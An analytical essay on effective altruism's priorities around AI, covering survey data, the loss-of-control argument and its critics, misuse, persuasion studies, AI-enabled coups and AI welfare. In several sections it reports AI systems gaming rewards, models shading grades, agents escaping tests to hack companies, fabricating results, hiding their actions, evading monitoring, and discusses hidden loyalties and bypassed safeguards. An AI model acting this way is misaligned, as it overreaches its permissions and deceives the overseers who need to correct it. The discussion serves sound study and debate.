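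Respondents who endorsed longtermism tended to rate AI risks higher. So did people who were comfortable backing long shots, and people who thought most of the future's value would lie in the experiences of digital minds. In 2022, 46% agreed that effects on the very long-term future are "the most important consideration when it comes to doing good", while 37% disagreed. The correlation between agreeing with that statement and preferring longtermist causes to near-term ones was about 0.46, so it accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in preferences. Longtermism can't explain the latest increase in concern about AI, because agreement with the statement slipped slightly between 2022 and 2024 while AI's rating went up.

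One reader of the 2024 results asked why AI counts as a longtermist cause, since many members expect the danger within ten years and could worry about it for the sake of people alive today. Moss answered that respondents who rated AI highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to the longtermist group as other respondents did. That doesn't settle the matter, because the group was labeled "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Someone who expected an AI disaster in 2030 and didn't care about the far future could reasonably have given resources to it.

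Concern about AI seems to go with the movement's more unusual ideas. Survey respondents who gave AI a high priority were more likely to reject the idea that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts. But ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security had little connection with any of the ideas in the survey.

### Complaints about the emphasis on AI

In the post-FTX survey that showed declining satisfaction with the community, Moss and his colleagues also asked members for their reasons. Of the 398 people who took the survey, 304 wrote an answer. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* reports that 16% of those 304 gave a "very important" reason that the researchers categorized as "Focus on AI risks/x-risks/longtermism". This category covered complaints that the community put too much emphasis on AI risks, existential risks ("x-risks") or longtermism.

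That comes to about 49 people, or 12% of everyone who took the survey. Slightly more people complained about how the movement chooses causes in general (22%), its leadership (20%), its record on diversity and inclusion (19%) and its scandals (18%). The complaints about choosing causes overlap heavily with those about AI. Rethink Priorities cautions against applying these percentages to the whole community, since they come only from people who explained their dissatisfaction. The question may also have missed people who thought AI got too much attention but had bigger complaints.

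AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, found much wider doubts when it surveyed about 250 active effective altruists in 2024. Only about 30% had a positive view of the movement's shift towards longtermist causes, and about 35% disagreed with it. Around 45% thought longtermist causes should not be the movement's main focus, and 25% thought they should. Respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but predicted that other members would put AI first. AE Studio concluded that members had misjudged one another's views.

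Moss disputed this in the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, where AE Studio had published its results. In the much larger EA Survey, animal welfare came well behind AI, and people working for EA organisations put AI and biosecurity at the top. He also pointed out that "promising" is ambiguous, because people may use it for a young field with room to grow even if they would give more money to an established one. In reply, AE Studio said it would give more weight to the EA Survey when deciding how to divide resources.

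Another problem is that AE Studio's survey of effective altruists left out anyone doing technical work on alignment, because AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers separately. Leaving them out would lower AI's rating and could explain part of the apparent misjudgement, since respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, including alignment researchers. The results are more useful on the shift towards longtermism, which the EA Survey had not covered directly. Moss and AE Studio agreed that at least a significant minority of members think the movement has gone too far in that direction.

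### One answer for every kind of AI risk

None of these figures show which dangers from AI members have in mind. The 2024 survey had only one item on AI, "AI risks", and the list Moss and Schmiess used in 2020 had only "Reducing risks from artificial intelligence". Someone afraid that a machine will escape human control gives the same answer as someone worried about engineered viruses, mass unemployment or biased hiring software. The link with longtermism suggests that many respondents are thinking of a catastrophe, but they could expect it to come from misalignment, misuse or a dictator with powerful AI.

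MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows that a survey can separate these risks. Experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk one by one. Even if organisations made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for several very different ones, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, unemployment and inequality, and centralised power. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for the movement's ordinary members. The EA Survey's most recent results also date from before 80,000 Hours turned to AI and Coefficient Giving multiplied its AI grants. One reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been no survey in 2025.

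The closest substitute is a small poll of leaders. In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered questions about different AI dangers, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. They also rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into each danger, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

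Respondents most strongly supported work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. It scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more effort. Work to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight preference for less. Respondents may still have worried about misalignment, since someone can think it the greatest danger and still want additional funding to go to a danger that fewer people are working on.

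How the organisers chose and prepared the group also affects these numbers. One critic complained that they had invited people who already shared a set of views, circulated memos by prominent members arguing for more work on human takeover, and then presented the answers as what the field's leaders think. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading them. An earlier survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had a related limitation, because it covered people working in AI safety and governance. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that these people had built their careers around the danger and were more worried than AI researchers in general.

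Even within this selected group, views on misalignment varied with how soon people expected AGI. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards putting more effort into preventing a misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards putting in less.

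## The case for putting loss of control first

The leaders polled in February 2026 leaned slightly against putting more effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Yet this danger brought AI into the movement, and the argument for putting it first has changed little since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives a short version. As AI systems become more capable, they get better at pursuing long-term goals without supervision. Some of those goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, partly because resources help with almost any goal. Systems with very different aims would therefore all have a reason to acquire them. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.

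Effective altruists who put loss of control first also argue that the outcome could be permanent and that few people are working to prevent it. Critics have objected to every step of the argument.

### The argument and the objections to it

The argument starts from the claim that AI may soon exceed people at most tasks. This could happen through continued improvement, even if AI systems never improve themselves at an ever-faster rate. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that they will, arguing in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures and that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving cites the rise of AI agents that write software and the unprecedented revenue growth of the leading AI companies as reasons to expect transformative AI sooner. The date is still a guess, but the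 claim that AI may soon exceed people at most tasks is much easier to believe than it was in 2016.

Such a system could have aims that its makers didn't intend because of how it is trained. Developers reward some kinds of behaviour rather than writing in goals line by line, so they can't be sure what the system has learned to pursue. Sometimes they reward the wrong thing. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that they had rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. Even when the reward is right, a system can learn the wrong lesson from it. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end.

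Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that nobody has shown that a capable AI must develop wants, though a note added in 2026 concedes that this might be starting to happen. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. When told that a negative judgment would get the transcript's author punished, the models judged positively about 74% of the time. When told that a positive judgment would lead to punishment, they did so 3% of the time. The models were apparently changing their grades to spare the author, which was not part of the task. This preference is mild and even kind, and it may only imitate how people write about punishment. But the argument for putting loss of control first only requires that a system act as if it had desires, whether or not they are real.

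If people can correct an AI system, its unintended aims are only a nuisance. People who worry about loss of control expect a capable system to resist correction, because it can't achieve its goal once someone switches it off or retrains it. Optimists answer that progress is gradual, so weak systems will misbehave first, developers will notice, and each repair will prepare them for the next, slightly stronger system. Rob Bensinger of MIRI disagrees in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which defends a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Testing the general while he is too weak to win a coup reveals little about what he will do once he is strong enough. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and stop him thinking about a coup, that repair would have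 to keep working when a coup could succeed.

The analogy explains well why good behaviour in a test might mislead. But it assumes that the general is already considering a coup and knows enough to hide it. If an AI system developed such plans before it learned to conceal them, its developers would get the warning that optimists expect.

Extinction is permanent by definition, and an AI system strong enough to defeat every government could presumably also keep them from regaining power. It is less obvious that an attempted takeover would succeed. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists this as unsettled, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before AI becomes superhuman. One hope is that well-behaved AI systems would help people stop the others. Bensinger replies that this happens only in stories about the future, but he is too dismissive,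 because developers already do it in a limited way. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, it is now common for one AI model to monitor another.

The claim that few people work on the problem has aged worst. If the whole field has grown as fast as Coefficient's grants, which are on course for six times their 2024 level, an extra dollar now scores about a sixth as much on neglectedness as it did two years ago. Coefficient says its main constraint is a shortage of its own staff, and the rest of the field is short of people too. These shortages are a better reason for a talented person to join than for a donor to give. Other dangers, such as deliberate misuse, may be more neglected.

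### What a tiny reduction in risk is worth

Suppose that a programme costs $40 million and lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive today, so the expected number of lives saved, meaning the average over many gambles of the same kind, is:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives

$40,000,000 ÷ 8,000 = $5,000 per life

That is close to GiveWell's figure of $5,500 for bednets. The calculation counts only people alive today, so even someone who rejects longtermism completely should rank the programme with the best health charities if the numbers are right. Even if it worked 200 times less well, it would be cheap compared with what rich countries' governments spend to save a life at home.

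The trouble is that the result depends entirely on the one-in-a-million figure:

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $500 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $50,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | $5 million |

Nobody can measure which row a real programme belongs in. Malaria researchers can compare villages that received nets with villages that did not, but nobody can run such a trial on extinction. If humanity survives, nobody will know whether the programme made the difference.

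To match the rate in the example, the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 would have to lower the chance of extinction by one in 40,000. If the chance is 5% to begin with, that means removing one two-thousandth of the danger, which seems a modest demand on the largest funder in a small field. It would mean removing a quarter of the danger if the chance is only one in 10,000, and that seems far too much to expect.

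An AI safety programme could also make things worse, which donors to bednets don't have to worry about as much. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. MacAskill says he is fairly agnostic about the pace, but he leans towards thinking that faster progress now would be mildly good, because it would alert society earlier and bring the most dangerous period forward to a time when scarce computing power would slow it down. Both sides take an AI takeover seriously, but they can't easily both be right about whether slowing AI today would save lives or lead to more deaths.

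### Adding future people

Longtermists think the $5,000 figure leaves out nearly everyone who matters, because it doesn't count future people. In 2013 Bostrom pointed out that if the Earth stayed habitable for another billion years and supported a billion people at a time, ten thousand trillion more people could live. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion expected lives, at less than half a cent each. Even if the programme were a thousand times less likely to work, it would cost less than $5 per expected life, far less than any health charity could achieve.

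Thorstad, whose doubts about runaway self-improvement came up earlier, has also attacked these numbers. His main objection, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), is that people who survive this century still have to survive all the later ones. Suppose that every century carries the same chance of extinction, *r*, and that a century of human life has a value of *v*. Surviving this century then secures a future worth *v* ÷ *r* on average, counting this century. A programme that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so its value is:

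(*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

Removing all of this century's risk would be worth one century of human life, which is an enormous good but far less than 10^16 lives. This value is the same however high the risk is, because a higher risk in every later century also means that there is less future to save.

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. If humanity faced a one-in-six chance of extinction every century, surviving this one would give it about six centuries on average. With 8 billion lives in each, the $40 million programme would save 48,000 expected lives, at about $830 each. Counting future people would then make the programme six times as cost-effective, rather than more than a million times.

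Ord doesn't think the risk will stay that high. He argues that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could reach safety afterwards. Well-aligned AI might bring about that safety by helping to prevent other disasters. Thorstad accepts that the huge numbers return if the risk falls far enough and stays low, but he thinks the reasons for expecting this are weak. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to cut its risk to about one in 14 million per century.

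In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad also objects that the largest estimates assume the population will grow until it fills the available room. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, so a long future might contain far fewer people than the planet could support.

None of this affects the $5,000 figure, which doesn't depend on future generations. Thorstad's objections are strongest against arguments that rely on a vast future to make up for a tiny probability. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone alive can make the case without appealing to a vast future, but still needs a good reason for the 5% estimate.

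### Near certainty and its critics

People who take the danger seriously disagree widely about how likely it is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. They compare training an AI system to evolution. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but people invented birth control and calorie-free sweeteners, which let them satisfy evolved desires while defeating the original purpose of those desires. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI to satisfy its own drives in equally strange ways once it has the power, and they think those ways are unlikely to include keeping people alive and well.

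In his review, MacAskill rejects the comparison with evolution as a guide to how hard alignment is. He argues that AI developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce systems that keep pursuing the intended goal in new surroundings. They can watch a system in many settings, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, look partly inside it, and train it away from any general desire for power. Defenders of the book answer that the comparison is only one step in its argument. They say some flaws may appear only after a system has reflected on its goals or built its own successors, and that no test can convincingly reproduce a situation in which the system really could take over.

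MacAskill has shown that developers have tools that evolution lacked. He has not shown that the tools are good enough, but he doesn't need to, because Yudkowsky and Soares are the ones who claim to be nearly sure. Bensinger explains that the book's defenders consider today's safety work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill makes the best point in the exchange when he asks how anyone can be so confident that all such work will fail, even with help from advanced AI and extra time. Bensinger expects that AI systems weak enough to trust would either get as stuck as human researchers or give confident wrong answers. That is a reasonable worry about relying on them, but it is far from proof that they can't help.

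Other reviewers had similar complaints. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and says it relies on premises they never fully explain. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is sympathetic to the claim that AI built with today's techniques would be fatal, but objects that the book often leaves out the condition about today's techniques, as its title does. That condition matters a great deal to the movement because it funds research into better techniques.

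MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", suggests a range of 1% to 40%, and puts his own estimate at 1–10%. He attributes much of his optimism to expecting slower progress. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years do now, though he puts the chance of much larger jumps at 10–20%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls that when he was making AI grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of more polished organisations. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander writes that most people in AI safety, including him, are uncertain and confused.

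Olvera says the people who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50% are a loud minority. She suspects that many of them privately think the chance is smaller and express certainty to get people to act. She bases this on conversations, and no survey has tested it. If she is right, the tactic can also discourage potential supporters. MacAskill describes a potential donor who took the danger very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that hopeless, and was annoyed to hear about it.

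The two sides also want different things from governments. MacAskill favours trying many partial measures at once, and he warns in his review that a halt is very unlikely and could let less careful developers catch up. Bensinger replies that many ideas that look politically hopeless suddenly stop looking that way. But after more discussion, he thought MacAskill probably agreed with much of what MIRI cares about most, including close monitoring of the computing power used for AI. MacAskill says it would be "extremely valuable" to have the option of slowing AI down later. A person can support that option whether they put the risk at 5% or 95%. The exact probability matters more for an immediate worldwide halt, because a halt would also delay whatever good AI could do.

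### The incidents of 2026

Yudkowsky, Soares and MacAskill were arguing mostly about systems that did not yet exist. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days. People had previously believed it was one or two. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped with METR's investigation, which was independent of OpenAI, though Redwood is one of Coefficient's largest grantees.

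Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had hacked three organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic blamed a failure of containment, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated environment.

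A model asked to practise hacking can do real damage on an unsealed network even if it has no tendency to escape. The OpenAI case fits the argument for loss of control much better, since the agents overcame a barrier and worked together in large numbers. It is good evidence that capable systems can pursue a narrow aim in ways their makers didn't intend. It also weakens the hope that separate AI systems would keep one another in check, at least when they are copies of the same model. But it is weak evidence that such systems would try to take over, because the agents were trying to beat a test, and nothing in METR's reported findings suggests that they sought lasting power or tried to stop people from shutting them down.

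An earlier warning came in May 2026, when METR published a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents fabricated results, and some tried to hide what they had done. The count doesn't show how often agents behave this way, but the attempts at concealment are close to what one would expect from Bensinger's story of the general.

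On 2 December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on how easily people can catch an agent doing something undesirable. Taylor and colleagues had tracked the properties that make this possible while testing new models before their release. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. This undercuts the case for relying on gradual progress, because developers can learn from weaker systems' mistakes only if they notice them. It doesn't mean that agents are misbehaving more often.

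## The case for working on misuse, manipulation and concentrated power

Even if researchers solve the problem of control, so that AI systems reliably do what their owners ask, an owner could still ask for a deadly virus or an army that takes orders from nobody else. Some effective altruists think the movement should put much more effort into preventing dangers like these. The leaders polled in February 2026 most wanted more work on stopping people from using AI to seize power.

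### MacAskill's proposal

MacAskill made the broadest case in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), which began as a memo for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who help run the movement. He wanted effective altruism to take on "the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well", with AI safety in the usual sense as only one part of it. He rejected two attitudes he had come across among members. Some, especially those busy with AI safety, thought the movement had done its job by noticing AI early and could now fade away. Others wanted to go back to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

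MacAskill kept global health, factory farming, AI safety and biological risk on his list of causes and added eleven more. The additions include AI-driven persuasion, coups by people using AI, preserving democracy, the welfare and rights of AI systems, and "AI character", meaning the values and habits developers should give their models. Cyberattacks are not on the list. He suggested that the new causes fill at least 30% of the movement's teaching material, and that about 15% of members work mainly on them at first, and 30% or more later.

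He argued for this mostly by applying the movement's usual test. In his view, the AI-related problems outside technical alignment and biological risk are together at least as big as those two, and fewer people work on them. Fellowships such as MATS train alignment researchers, and some companies offer them starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares. Nothing similar exists for someone who wants to prevent a coup. He added that the movement had become "intellectually adrift" and that working on new problems would revive it.

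A reader posting as cb distrusted that last reason because it starts from the movement's troubles rather than from how to do good. Another reader, Nick Laing, said the movement was achieving plenty without new ideas, citing GiveWell's record fundraising from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill answered that he expects more change in the next two decades than in the past couple of centuries, so it would be surprising if the old priorities stayed right throughout.

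Some of the most useful criticism in replies to MacAskill's post came from people who share his concerns. Raymond D works on gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will lose influence bit by bit as institutions come to depend on AI. He thinks effective altruists tend to see problems in terms of individuals and consequences, and he would not want to double the number of people in these areas if all the newcomers thought that way. Benjamin M. said AI ethicists were already working on some of the problems, such as AI's effect on democracy. If so, counting only people inside the movement makes MacAskill's causes look more neglected than they are.

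David Reinstein complained that some of the new causes were little more than shorthand. MacAskill has since supplied some of the detail in *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, published it in March 2026.

### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

Biological risk was an established cause in the movement long before MacAskill's post. Few people know how to make a biological weapon, and hardly any of them want to. AI could weaken this protection by giving malicious amateurs help that previously only a trained scientist could give. AI companies train their models to refuse such requests, but people find ways around the refusals. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports on tests of more than 30 leading models by the UK's AI Security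 Institute (AISI). The institute said the models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, and that all were vulnerable to techniques for overriding their safeguards.

An amateur who knew more than an expert would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to do the expert's work, and would have to avoid getting caught. Nobody knows how much good advice would reduce these difficulties. But people can work on this risk without believing that any particular attempt would succeed, because one release of a contagious virus could kill millions.

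Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and, by September, more than $150 million in 2026. That is still much less than the $1 billion it expects to commit to AI safety this year. Biosecurity has an advantage for donors who can't decide which danger from AI is greatest, because protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks would help against a virus whether a terrorist or a misaligned AI system released it.

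A cyberattack usually takes many steps. The attacker gets into a network, then moves from machine to machine to find something worth stealing or breaking. Skilled teams can already do this, but their time is expensive, and AI agents could make the work cheap enough for far more people to attempt. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI notes that its simulated networks lack the active defenders and security tools of a well-protected company, so the result doesn't show that a bank would be as easy to break into. But in the July attack on Hugging Face, agents broke into a real company, even though nobody had asked them to.

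Safeguards on the best models may not protect anyone for long. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. In 2025, AISI found that these open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at cyber tasks, and it later measured a smaller gap. It warned that open models might not match the most recent jumps in ability. If they keep up, a company that prevents misuse of its own model mainly gives defenders several months to prepare. Defenders can use that time well, because the same models are getting better at finding flaws to repair.

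### Can AI change people's minds?

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball. Users noticed at once. People who worry about manipulation fear a less obvious version, in which a company or government adjusts a popular chatbot to nudge millions of users without their knowing.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest test of AI persuasion. It describes three experiments in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Model size and tailoring arguments to the individual mattered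 less. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg says that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as huge commercial ones. Restricting access to the biggest models would therefore not prevent this kind of misuse. Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots* also reports a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy.

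*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a separate experiment, published in *Nature*, that tested views of presidential candidates. More than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

People also persuade one another, so it matters whether AI does it better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight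 hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Comparison | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The last row helps explain the others. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its advantage disappeared. It seems to win by supplying a lot of information quickly, not through special insight into human weakness. The advantage still matters in practice, since in another of the experiments AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

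All these participants had agreed to talk with someone who was trying to persuade them, which most people outside an experiment don't do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to recreate ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

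The secret campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and his colleagues estimated that if the policy were on a ballot, the secret campaign would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

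The secret campaign had few opportunities to persuade people. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, 40% of the people in the campaign never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But that explains only part of the gap between the secret campaign and an open conversation. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Subtle arguments probably persuade less than direct ones. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect as soon as it ended. In a side experiment, people discussed social media with a chatbot that praised it, and the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations within three weeks.

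This is the best evidence so far on secret persuasion in everyday use, and it makes the danger look much smaller than the earlier experiments did. Coefficient Giving paid for the research, which counts against any suspicion that research funded by the movement produces only alarming results. Still, the experiment covered only one policy, and the chatbot had to wait for an opening, which a user who asks how to vote would provide. Persuasion might also matter most when a system has to convince only a few people. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI system could influence its auditors.

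Real propagandists have trouble finding an audience too. OpenAI has published reports on influence campaigns whose accounts it banned, including Iranian ones, and says most of these campaigns drew little engagement. OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it catches, and better ones may be harder to catch.

### How a few people could take control

Dictators need soldiers to obey them and officials to carry out their orders, so a coup can fail if enough people refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. The report considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design.

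The most direct route is through the armed forces. A head of state could insist that military robots put his or her commands above the law. Those robots could then carry out a coup that human soldiers would have resisted. Strikes would achieve little if AI could also replace the strikers. The plotters might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

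A company's chief executive could pursue a coup less visibly by building a hidden loyalty into the company's AI systems. If those systems design their successors, they can pass the loyalty on, and a government may eventually buy the later systems and put them in charge of weapons. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. A coup would be easier if the plotters kept the strongest AI to themselves, because they could use it for planning while everyone else relied on weaker systems to detect the plot.

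Davidson and his co-authors illustrate this with a story set in 2030. The US government puts a scientist called Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and orders them to make all later systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect the secret loyalty because his project is so far ahead of them. The armed forces adopt the technology, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House.

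Much would have to happen first, including the armed forces coming to rely on autonomous weapons. The scenario is most plausible if one project is far ahead of its rivals, as the authors recognise. Several companies with similar models would find it easier to expose one another. But if a government merged those companies for national security, possibly with good intentions, it would remove that protection.

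The authors recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, sharing information about what the strongest systems can do, and protecting the training process from insiders. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they hope leaders will agree to them now, while nobody knows who would end up with the most power. One reader was less hopeful and suggested that a leader who fears a coup might install allies at the AI companies or race even faster against China.

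MacAskill puts much of his hope in how AI systems behave. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a 2026 interview, he argues that the character of AI models is among the most important and neglected influences on the future. A model that refused to help anyone seize power would be a serious obstacle to someone trying to do so. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* proposed that companies should never train a purely obedient version of a model, even for internal use. Another objected that if the model's values turned out to be bad, people might be unable to change them. The first reader was worried about misuse and the second about loss of control, and a safeguard against one can make the other more likely.

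### Would a human takeover be better than an AI takeover?

Davidson has argued that one person ruling the world might be even worse than an AI takeover. Others think it would be much less bad, because a human ruler would probably keep people alive and share at least some of their values. Davidson and colleagues reply that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, it would still be worth working on because so few people are trying to prevent it.

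A reader then pointed out an awkward consequence of that figure. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value, while a human takeover would destroy 10% of it and end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. By this arithmetic, anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should prefer the human one. The leaders polled in February 2026 gave a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the objection would apply to many of them.

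The best reply in the discussion was that successful coups would not happen in average circumstances. The plotters would have to trust their AI completely, because most people would oppose the plan and could not help them monitor the AI. If the AI seized the country and then handed power to the plotters as instructed, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway, so the coup would mostly have replaced a future in which nobody took over. This reply is persuasive, but it depends on the AI really giving up power. A misaligned system could keep a human leader in place for a while to help it deal with other countries.

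For many practical purposes, the argument makes little difference. An audit that can find a hidden loyalty to a chief executive in an AI model should also be more likely to find a hidden aim that nobody intended.

### The welfare of AI systems

MacAskill's list also covers harm to AI systems. Members who take this seriously fear that some future systems will be able to suffer, and that companies will run them in enormous numbers without knowing or caring whether they do. A similar worry motivates work on AI systems' economic and political rights.

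Other members don't want to make AI welfare a priority. One reader objected to the movement's emphasis on AI safety and thought altruists should help where suffering is beyond doubt, as in poor countries. That objection applies even more strongly to the feelings of machines. Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who doesn't call himself an effective altruist, argued in the replies to MacAskill's post that AI welfare may require a good understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have long sought. Rights for AI systems could also make them harder to correct or switch off, so people who fear losing control of AI have a reason to settle the question of consciousness before granting any.

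### Are these problems as important as loss of control?

RobertM, who works at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, thinks that once AI far surpasses humans, humans will no longer steer the future, whether it turns out well or badly. Preserving democracy or limiting persuasion would then matter mainly if it helped to produce a friendly AI. On this view, MacAskill's new causes mostly distract from the problem of building such an AI, on which everything else depends.

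Toby Ord replied that even a very high risk of AI takeover doesn't justify ignoring other problems. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of falling to an AI takeover and, if it escapes, a 90% chance of wasting most of the future in some other way. Its chance of a really good future is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Completely solving either problem raises that to 10%. Halving both risks raises it to 55% × 55%, or about 30%, and is probably easier.

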